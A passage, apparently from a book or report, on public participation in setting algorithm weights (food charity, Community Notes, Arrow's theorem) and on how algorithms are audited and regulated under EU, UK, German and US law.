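They also advised against using their weights in a real exchange. Patients, surgeons and donors had not taken part, and the participants had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission.

### A food charity's algorithm

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with people who had a direct interest in the result. They partnered with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and asks volunteers to drive it to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, sometimes more than 100 times a day, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the food. Sending food to the neediest places might mean longer drives, so the charity had to balance need against distance.

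Over a year, the researchers took donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff through these steps:

1. Interviews identified the factors people cared about, such as travel time, local poverty and how recently an organisation had received food.
2. Each participant chose between 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, and software learned a model from the choices.
3. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Fifteen people compared the two models and picked the one that represented them better. Ten picked the learned model and five their own rules.
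4. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations. The *Borda rule* combines the rankings: with five options, a first place earns four points, a second place three, and a last place none.
5. A member of staff sees the top twelve, with an explanation of how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

Participants thought the groups should have unequal power. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Even the donors wanted little say, because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

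The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations.

| Measure | Staff's decisions | Collective algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (0 is equal, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

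Public participation explains only part of the improvement. Choosing organisations at random would have lowered inequality even further, to 32, so almost any method that stopped staff from returning to familiar names would have helped. But the participants' weights also favoured poorer areas, which a random choice would not have done. The researchers did not compare the result with an algorithm designed by staff alone, which would have shown what the other groups added. In the test, they also assumed that organisations would accept the food and that volunteers would turn up to deliver it.

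The answers depended on how the question was asked. One staff member put travel time first when she compared pairs, because they reminded her of real deliveries, but put poverty and income first when she wrote rules. She eventually chose the model based on pairs because she found it more practical, though either could be said to express her values. Bonnefon and colleagues had found a similar split among people who approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others but did not want to buy one.

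The system had not gone into service when the study appeared in 2019. *Current Projects*, a page from Lee's laboratory at UT Austin, describes continuing work on how to extend the method to other places while still considering local interests.

### Notes that opponents agree on

Community Notes on X combines people's judgements in a different way. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In its basic form, the published scoring method predicts each rating like this:

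rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings, so nobody has to state their politics. People who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint numbers. When one camp likes a note and the other dislikes it, the last term accounts for the difference. Only the note's general helpfulness counts towards publication.

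Suppose 80 raters belong to one camp and 20 to the other. 90% of the large camp and 10% of the small one approve of note P, while 70% of each camp approve of note Q. P wins a simple count by 74 votes to 70. The scoring method in effect gives each camp equal weight, so Q wins with an average approval of 70% to P's 50%. A large camp therefore cannot get a note published by numbers alone. But either camp can block a note, including a true one that its members would prefer not to hear.

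Notes reduce sharing when they appear, but they tend to appear late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues tracked about 40,000 posts for a 2025 paper, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. Once a note was attached, people reposted the post about 46% less than they would have without it. Over the post's whole life the reduction was under 12%, because most of the sharing had already happened. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found in 2025 that more than 90% of notes had never been published. X began letting AI programs write notes that year, which could speed up the writing, but notes must still wait for human raters to agree.

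The same principle can rank ordinary posts. Stray and colleagues' Diverse Approval ranker applied it, but used a language model to predict approval across party lines instead of asking people.

### Deliberation

Citizens' assemblies, unlike these methods, require participants to persuade each other. People chosen by lot hear from experts, discuss the question over several weekends and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended in 2017 that the country change its ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year. That assembly could take its time over one question, but a feed has dozens of weights that change every few weeks. An assembly would be a poor way to set them, though it could decide what goals they should serve.

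AI companies have tried lighter versions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic trained a model on the rules that won broad support. This model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own rules and showed less social bias in tests. But Anthropic decided how to merge the proposals and what to do with the model afterwards.

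### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Even a public that answers carefully may have no coherent collective view. Suppose a volunteer, a pantry manager and a staff member each rank three goals for a food charity's algorithm.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Short drives | Equal turns | Greatest need |
| Pantry manager | Equal turns | Greatest need | Short drives |
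| Member of staff | Greatest need | Short drives | Equal turns |

Two of the three prefer short drives to equal turns, two prefer equal turns to greatest need, and two prefer greatest need to short drives. So whichever goal the charity adopts, a majority would prefer a different one.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Take any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. Arrow's theorem is that such a rule cannot meet all of these conditions:

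- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

The Borda rule breaks the second condition. In an example adapted from Noothigattu and colleagues, two models rank five pantries. One ranks them Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dell, Elm, and the other ranks them Dell, Elm, Ash, Birch, Cedar. Ash wins with six points to Dell's five. If Birch and Cedar are closed that day, Dell wins by three points to two, although neither model's ranking of Ash against Dell has changed.

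Arrow's conditions can all be met in some cases. Majority voting meets them when there are only two options, or when the options lie along a line and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. The weight *w* that a car gives its passengers could be such a case, and the middle of everyone's favourite values would then beat any other in a majority vote. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that use numerical scores instead of rankings. The averaged weights of Noothigattu and colleagues always produce a consistent order, but this relies on the assumption that one person's score of 3 means the same as another's. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to give up on collective choice, but it does mean that whoever picks the voting rule has some power over the outcome and should have to justify that rule.

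### When the majority sets the weights

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine how averaging affects a minority. Their model divides the population into two groups, with the same weights for everyone within a group. They ask how often the car's choice matches the minority's preference when the groups disagree.

Suppose the minority makes up 30% of the population. If the two groups agree on half of all cases, averaging the weights produces the minority's preferred outcome in about 26% of the disputes. If they agree on only one case in six, that figure falls to about 13%. The minority therefore has the least influence when the groups differ most, which is when it has the most at stake. A separate majority vote on each case would be even worse for the minority, which would lose every dispute.

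The outcome gets worse when people answer strategically. If the minority exaggerates its position, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average equals what the majority wanted. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever this process reaches a stable point, the majority wins every dispute. It may never reach one if the groups are nearly equal in size and almost completely opposed.

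Lee and colleagues thought this kind of manipulation virtually impossible in their system, because a participant cannot foresee how a model will affect thousands of future deliveries. That is plausible for 23 people and a food charity, but less plausible for a car maker or a political campaign, which could afford to simulate the algorithm and tell its supporters how to answer. Visitors to the Moral Machine had no reason to lie, because their answers were not going to control any car.

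The alternatives also have defects. Taking the middle value of each weight instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate in this model, but the majority then wins every dispute, even if everyone is honest. Another method uses the weights of one person picked at random. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority gets its way 30% of the time. But few people would accept a lottery to settle the ethics of a car fleet, and if the operator drew a new person for each case, the same car would treat the same situation differently from one day to the next. Feffer and colleagues conclude that better voting rules will not be enough, and that people with conflicting values also need ways to argue and reach a settlement.

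### Who counts as society?

Every project has to decide whom to ask. The Moral Machine surveyed people with internet access and spare time, and the kidney study surveyed paid online workers. The first version of the food charity's algorithm gave 11% of the votes to shops and none to the people who receive the food. Lee and colleagues explained that these clients knew little about how deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so pantry staff spoke on their behalf, though the researchers planned to include clients later. All but one of the participants were white.

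Meg Young, who studies technology governance, argues that the people a system affects most should direct its design, because they know which problems need solving. This is a better starting point than asking whoever turns up, but it leaves open how to divide votes between people with different kinds of stake. A robotaxi affects a blind pedestrian, a taxi driver and a commuter in different ways, and giving each person one vote favours the largest group. The participants in Pittsburgh could settle their own voting shares because they trusted each other and broadly agreed on the charity's mission, but drivers and cyclists may not have that trust or agreement.

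### Did anyone agree to the contract?

A contract normally binds people because they accepted it. The philosopher David Hume objected in 1748 that hardly anyone had accepted a social contract. He wrote that saying people consent to a government by staying in the country is like saying that a man carried onto a ship while asleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. The same objection applies to many algorithms. A pedestrian can avoid robotaxis only by avoiding the streets, and a Dutch parent had no other childcare benefit to apply for. A person who leaves X still shares an electorate with people who read it.

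Defenders of the contract can answer that consent need only be hypothetical. Rawls argued that an arrangement is fair if reasonable people would have agreed to it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If people would have agreed to the terms, that may suggest the terms are fair, but then the reason to accept them is their fairness, and the agreement adds nothing. This is a serious problem for algorithms, because a company could always claim that reasonable people would have accepted its weights.

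Rahwan can avoid the difficulty if the contract is a continuing arrangement with elections, complaints and revisions. Its legitimacy would then depend on whether people can change the terms, rather than on consent they never actually gave. A one-time survey doesn't give people that ability. Awad and colleagues noted that preferences may change once self-driving cars have killed people. If they do, a car that still followed the answers from 2016 would be acting on preferences the public no longer holds.

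### Is the public competent?

Lippmann wrote that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". Rahwan replied that the public only needs to supply the values and can leave the facts to experts.

The experiments support that reply only in part. In Pittsburgh, people with no programming background built models that predicted most of their later choices. The learned models were right between 56% and 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but they found that several cared just as much about need.

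But values are hard to separate from facts in the kidney study. People ranked heavy drinkers low, perhaps because some thought drinkers deserved a kidney less and others thought a drinker's transplant was more likely to fail. The first reason is a value, while the second is a medical prediction that a surgeon could have corrected. The weights reflect only the combined effect. A public body that wanted the values alone would have to tell people the prognosis before asking them to choose, as a citizens' assembly would.

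Rahwan also suggested measuring people's values without asking them, by analysing how they react on social media when an algorithm does something wrong. This now looks unwise, because the loudest reactions come from a minority of users, and feed ranking helps determine which reactions people see.

### Consultation without power

Lee and colleagues distinguish systems whose designers listen to the public and then decide from systems that put people's models directly into the algorithm. The second kind gives participants more influence, but an operator can still switch it off. X can rewrite the scoring of Community Notes at any time. Saxena, Kahn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, called for new methods of involving the public in government algorithms, though better methods of asking, while useful, do not oblige anyone to act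 on the answers.

Facebook once formally accepted such a duty. From 2009 it let users vote on changes to its policies and promised to treat the result as binding if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted on a package of changes that included abolishing the votes, and 88% of them were against it. Because turnout was below the threshold of roughly 300 million, Facebook treated the result as advisory and abolished the votes.

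## Who checks what these algorithms do?

Facebook could abolish its users' votes because nobody outside the company had the power to enforce its promise. An outside check needs evidence of how an algorithm behaves, and someone who can order a change when that behaviour breaks the rules. Auditors have fairly good methods for collecting the evidence, but the power to order changes is much less consistent. As of December 2026, it depends on whether the algorithm ranks posts, drives a car, allocates a benefit or manages a worker.

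### Why auditors test behaviour

In an audit, someone other than an algorithm's operator tests its behaviour against a stated standard. Reading the source code is a poor substitute, because a learning system's behaviour depends heavily on its data. Rahwan cites a study in which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney ran web searches for names and counted the results. She found that names common among African Americans brought up advertisements suggesting that the person had an arrest record. An advertising system could produce that pattern without any code about race, for example by learning which advertisements people click on beside which names.

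One way to audit a system is to give it invented cases that differ in a single respect. Suppose an auditor sends a hiring algorithm 1,000 pairs of applications, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. In 900 pairs, the algorithm recommends both applicants or neither. In the other 100, it recommends only the man 65 times and only the woman 35 times. If the name made no difference, those 100 pairs would split like coin tosses, and a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

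This test isolates the effect of the name but misses discrimination that works through a proxy. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined would have passed such a test, because it would have given the same score to two invented patients who differed only in race, and its bias could be detected only in real patients' records.

Auditors can test a feed with invented users. For *Driven into Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International set up TikTok accounts that posed as 13-year-olds and showed an interest in mental health. After five or six hours, almost half of the videos they received were about mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times as many as for accounts with no such interest. Tests like this show how a feed responds to a viewing pattern, but not how many real teenagers watch that way. A system may also behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's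 emissions software did.

Donated data come from real users, who install a browser extension that records their feed, as in the experiments on political beliefs, or ask a platform for a copy of their data and pass it on. The main weakness is that the sample may include too few of the people affected by a rare harm. If a feed leads one user in 200 to watch a long run of videos about self-harm, 1,000 volunteers would include about five such people, and fewer if the most vulnerable users are less likely to volunteer. These projects also depend on the platform's tolerance. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group, recruited about 1,500 volunteers to study Instagram but ended the project in 2021 after what it considered a legal threat from Facebook, which denied threatening to sue.

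Both methods describe the system as it was during the audit. Rahwan suggests continuous monitoring, in which a program measures the bias of a news filter in real time and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The threshold is hard to set. If a regulator tracks 50 measures each week, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, two or three alarms will go off in an ordinary week and staff may start to ignore them. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but delay the discovery of a real change.

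### Who can see, complain and order a change

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) proposes four questions for any rule about AI: who is affected, what harm the rule tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the harm. A rule that covers only the first two helps the authorities see a system but gives the people affected no way to respond. The table compares the main laws on similar questions.

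| Rules | Who can see how the system works | Who can complain | Who can order a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (feeds) | European Commission, auditors, approved researchers | Users, to a national regulator | European Commission, for the largest platforms |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Transport secretary, incident inspectors | No special route | Transport secretary |
| Germany's 2021 autonomous driving law | Federal Motor Transport Authority | No special route, but injured people can sue | Federal Motor Transport Authority |
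| US federal vehicle safety law | NHTSA, largely through crash reports and investigations | Anyone, by petition to NHTSA | NHTSA, through recalls |
| EU data protection law | The person affected, in outline; data protection authorities | The person affected | Data protection authorities and courts |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (mostly from December 2027) | National authorities; the public, in outline | Anyone who suspects a breach | National authorities |
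| Public algorithm registers | Anyone, in outline | Depends on other laws | Nobody, under the register itself |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Workers, their representatives and authorities | Workers and their representatives | National authorities and courts |

### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the law firm Freshfields. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. They must also explain why some parameters matter more than others, but need not publish the weights. A platform could therefore disclose that it considers likes and replies without revealing that a reply counts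 ten times as much as a like.

Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests. A chronological feed of followed accounts can meet this requirement. The platform can still make the profiled feed the default. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ruled against Meta for making the alternative hard to find and returning users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, brought the case, so bodies other than the Commission can also get such duties enforced.

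Article 17, as published by the Council of the European Union, requires a platform to give users specific reasons if it demotes their post because the post is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. This does not cover posts that rank low because the model predicts few replies. Ordinary ranking weights affect far more posts than moderators do, but users cannot demand an explanation each time those weights work against them.

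The largest platforms must also assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including how their recommender systems contribute to these risks, and take effective steps to reduce them. Each platform pays an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. Researchers can apply for access to internal data under rules in force since 29 October 2025, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Delegated act on data access enters into force* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them.

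That access could matter because platforms run experiments that outsiders cannot. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which showed that the company had withheld from about 10% of its users changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing those users with the rest would give far better evidence than 1,000 volunteers could supply.

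### The cases against X and TikTok

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists breaches of three duties, which concerned the blue checkmarks that X sells, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to public data. None concerned how X ranks posts, but the Commission widened a separate investigation of X's recommender system in January 2026.

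X had 90 working days to fix the problems with advertising and research data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan and gave the company another six months to carry it out. X agreed to speed up researchers' applications and stop banning eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. An external audit will follow. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) adds that the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had judged the audit arrangements and the overall plan insufficient. The Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must consider. The audit will therefore come more than 13 months after the fine, and X can change its ranking weights several times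 in that period.

The Commission examined TikTok's algorithm much more closely. On 6 November 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that the "For You" feed draws some users into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. Martin reports that they obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

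According to the Commission, TikTok's attempts to vary the feed do not work, refreshing it helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button loses its effect after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want instead of on signals such as how long they watch. This would change the feed's objective function, much as the studies of stated preferences would suggest. The proposed KIDS Act would similarly stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to choose what children see.

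The finding is not final, and TikTok can examine the evidence and reply. The company called an earlier finding about addictive design "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Officials sensibly keep their exact test methods secret so that platforms can't adjust their feeds just for the tests, but this also prevents independent researchers from repeating them.

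Elected governments and the European Parliament passed the DSA, but it does not specify how many sad videos in a row are too many. Commission officials have to decide that, with advice from experts. They are more accountable to the public than TikTok's engineers, but users still have little say in the decision.

### Cars in Britain, Germany and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write safety principles for self-driving cars. Under section 2, the principles must aim to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The secretary must consult representatives of the industry, road users and road safety groups, and lay the principles before Parliament. An approved company is responsible for how its car drives, and the secretary can require changes, impose fines or withdraw approval.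 The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than average driving. Waymo's crash record does not by itself show that its cars meet that standard, because the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. In a 2022 study, Waymo compared its software with a simulated driver who was sober and always watching the road. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the simulated driver avoided 62.5% of collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The result is encouraging, but Waymo built both the software and the model of the human driver.

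The British standard also leaves open how a car should divide risk among road users. A car could be safer than a careful driver on average and still pass cyclists closely to protect its occupants. The principles could set a separate risk limit for each group of road users to prevent this, and cyclists' organisations can use the consultation to ask for one.

Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving allows driverless cars in approved areas if a human "technical supervisor" can switch them off or authorise a manoeuvre. The car must put human life above property. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics such as age or sex. This last rule follows the 2017 report of Germany's ethics commission, which also concluded that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

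An auditor can easily test the ban on personal characteristics by changing a simulated pedestrian's age and checking whether the car's path changes. The ban would rule out many of the preferences the Moral Machine collected. But it does not specify how much room to give a cyclist, because "cyclist" describes what someone is doing on the road, and a planner could need that information to protect them. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand a car's driving data and restrict its permit, and the vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries even when not at fault.

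The United States has no equivalent federal approval. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards if it finds a safety defect. Anyone can petition it to investigate. In January 2025 the agency proposed a voluntary programme in which companies would accept more independent assessment and reporting, partly in return for easier exemptions from standards written for human drivers. A House bill drafted in early 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require companies to prepare a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough.

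The same draft would raise the number of exempt vehicles a manufacturer may sell each year from 2,500 to 90,000 and limit states' power to regulate how automated cars perform. National rules would spare companies from meeting 50 different standards. But the strongest recent intervention was California's order keeping Waymo off the state's freeways. A federal law that weakened such powers would need to give NHTSA the staff and authority to act as quickly.

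### Automated decisions about a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises come with safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, for example, a person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

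The word "solely" weakens the rule, because an organisation could avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. A woman in Germany had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, supplied information about her to the lender. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender could have said that its employee made the decision, SCHUFA could have said that the lender did, and the applicant would have had nobody to challenge.

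An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, a regulator or court would have to weigh that claim against her rights.

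These rulings could apply to welfare systems like the Dutch one. A tax authority might argue that the official who reviewed each high score made the decision. But families' payments stopped before that review, so the score itself might count as a decision under the SCHUFA reasoning. Courts can also strike down the legal basis for a whole system. In 2020 a court in The Hague did this to SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government databases to look for welfare fraud, partly because nobody outside the government could check how its risk model worked.

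### The AI Act and public registers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats systems that decide who gets or loses essential public benefits as "high-risk". It also puts many systems for credit scoring, school admissions, hiring and managing workers in this category. Providers will have to control risks, check their data for bias, keep logs and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. People will be able to demand an explanation of a significant decision based on such a system's output, even if an official made the final decision.

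Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, someone refused a benefit has to rely on the GDPR and national law. Even then, the providers of most welfare systems will check their own compliance before launch, without an outside auditor. Authorities can investigate later and order corrections.

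The act will also miss some harmful systems because it covers only software that *infers* how to produce its output, not programs that simply carry out rules written by people. A European version of Robodebt's income averaging would probably fall outside it. The older GDPR would offer more protection in such a case because it covers automated processing of personal data, however simple.

Public algorithm registers let anyone look up which systems a government uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched theirs in 2020, and the Dutch government opened a national one in 2022. Britain made similar records compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 had been published by January 2025. Missing entries can matter as much as misleading ones, because people can't challenge a system they don't know about.

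A register entry describes what an agency intends its system to do. Smart Check had an entry in Amsterdam's register, but some of its faults became apparent only during the live pilot. Registers would be more useful if they included the results of such tests, with the number of people wrongly selected in each group.

Gaikwad and colleagues cite a study that found Canada's federal register made systems visible but gave people no way to contest them. In the United States, federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since 2020. A 2024 memorandum required agencies to tell affected people and let them opt out. Its 2025 replacement dropped both requirements but kept human oversight and appeals, though an appeal is of limited use to someone who does not know that AI influenced the decision.

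North Carolina's rules direct state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but also state that this creates no enforceable right. If an agency sends no notice, the person concerned has to rely on the agency's superiors to object. Gaikwad and colleagues drew on nine interviews and 49 documents from 19 states, so their account may not describe governments elsewhere. The distinction between an agency's duty and a person's right still applies to any of the laws in the table.

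### Managing platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives unusually detailed rights to people managed by algorithms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms such as ride-hailing companies must tell workers which automated systems affect their jobs and pay, the main parameters those systems use, and how important each parameter is. Platforms must give workers' representatives fuller information, and representatives at large platforms can consult an expert at the company's expense.

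At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their systems' decisions affect workers, together with workers' representatives. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can ask for a review of the decision, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

These rules address a problem that drivers had in Binns and colleagues' study, where they could not see how Uber set their pay, though the directive does not cover Britain. The rules do not give workers a veto over the pay formula. If a union learns that a platform has lowered the weight on waiting time, it can bargain or complain, but its success will depend on its strength and on national labour law.

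An earlier case under the GDPR suggests that platforms may resist. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts automatically, with little more than symbolic involvement by its staff, and ordered the company to explain the decisions. A lower court later held that Uber had not fully complied and owed €584,000 in penalties. The drivers won these rulings only after years of litigation, with the support of a workers' data rights group.

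### Do audits change behaviour?

Public audits have sometimes led to quick improvements. In 2018, *Gender Shades* found that face-analysis systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for that group.

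The timing and size of the improvements suggest that the publicity mattered, although the comparison isn't a randomised experiment. The companies also had an easy problem compared with those raised by other wide-reaching algorithms, because everyone agreed that fewer errors would be better and fixing them didn't drive users away. By contrast, people might spend less time on a feed that stopped rewarding arguments.

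Enforcement can work on such commercial features too. In 2024 the Commission opened a case about the addictive effects of a TikTok scheme that gave users in France and Spain points for watching videos. TikTok withdrew the scheme and promised not to bring it back in the EU, and the Commission made that promise legally binding. TikTok could remove the scheme without redesigning its main feed, so the "rabbit hole" case will be a harder test of enforcement.

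A 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Justice Department required Meta to make the people who saw a housing advertisement more closely resemble the audience eligible to see it, and set numerical targets. By the end of 2023, the share of each sex could differ between the two groups by no more than 10% for 91.7% of advertisements, and the same limit applied to estimated race for 81%. An independent reviewer checked the figures.

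Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the resulting system in 2025 and found that it reduced these differences. But it also made each person more expensive to reach, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The terms allowed Meta to reduce a disparity by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group, even if no more people in the other group saw it. This is the same levelling-down problem as in the ethical trajectory planner. An enforceable number changed Meta's behaviour, but the parties could have chosen a better one, such as how many people in each group saw the advertisement.

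### Compliance on paper

New York City shows how an audit law can fail. Since 2023 employers there have had to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The law also does not require employers to stop using a tool that performs badly in the audit.

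Even detailed risk reports can omit the main risk. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok, the AI chatbot built into the platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to create at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. One of X's reports had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An auditor who checked only whether X had followed its own procedures for the listed risks could have missed that the reports left out Grok.

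TikTok's 2025 report discussed repeated exposure to similar videos. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that TikTok supported its rating of the remaining risk with figures on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. But the tool meant to break up rabbit holes acts on videos that do not break the rules, so those figures do not measure whether it works. TikTok also measured its user controls by how many people adopted them, without showing that those people then saw fewer harmful sequences of videos.

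Meta's annual risk assessments may have had even less effect. On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company had identified this risk, and the risk remained largely unchanged over its first four annual reports. If the finding stands, four years of assessments did not make Meta deal with the problem.

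The reports are still useful to a regulator that is prepared to act on them. TikTok can hardly claim it did not know about rabbit holes when it described them in its own assessments. The Commission could get more from future reports by asking for a specific measure, such as how many of the next 100 videos a user is shown after watching three about sadness are also about sadness, with and without TikTok's safeguards. Researchers with access to the data could then check the answer, and the Commission could order a change if the safeguards made no difference.
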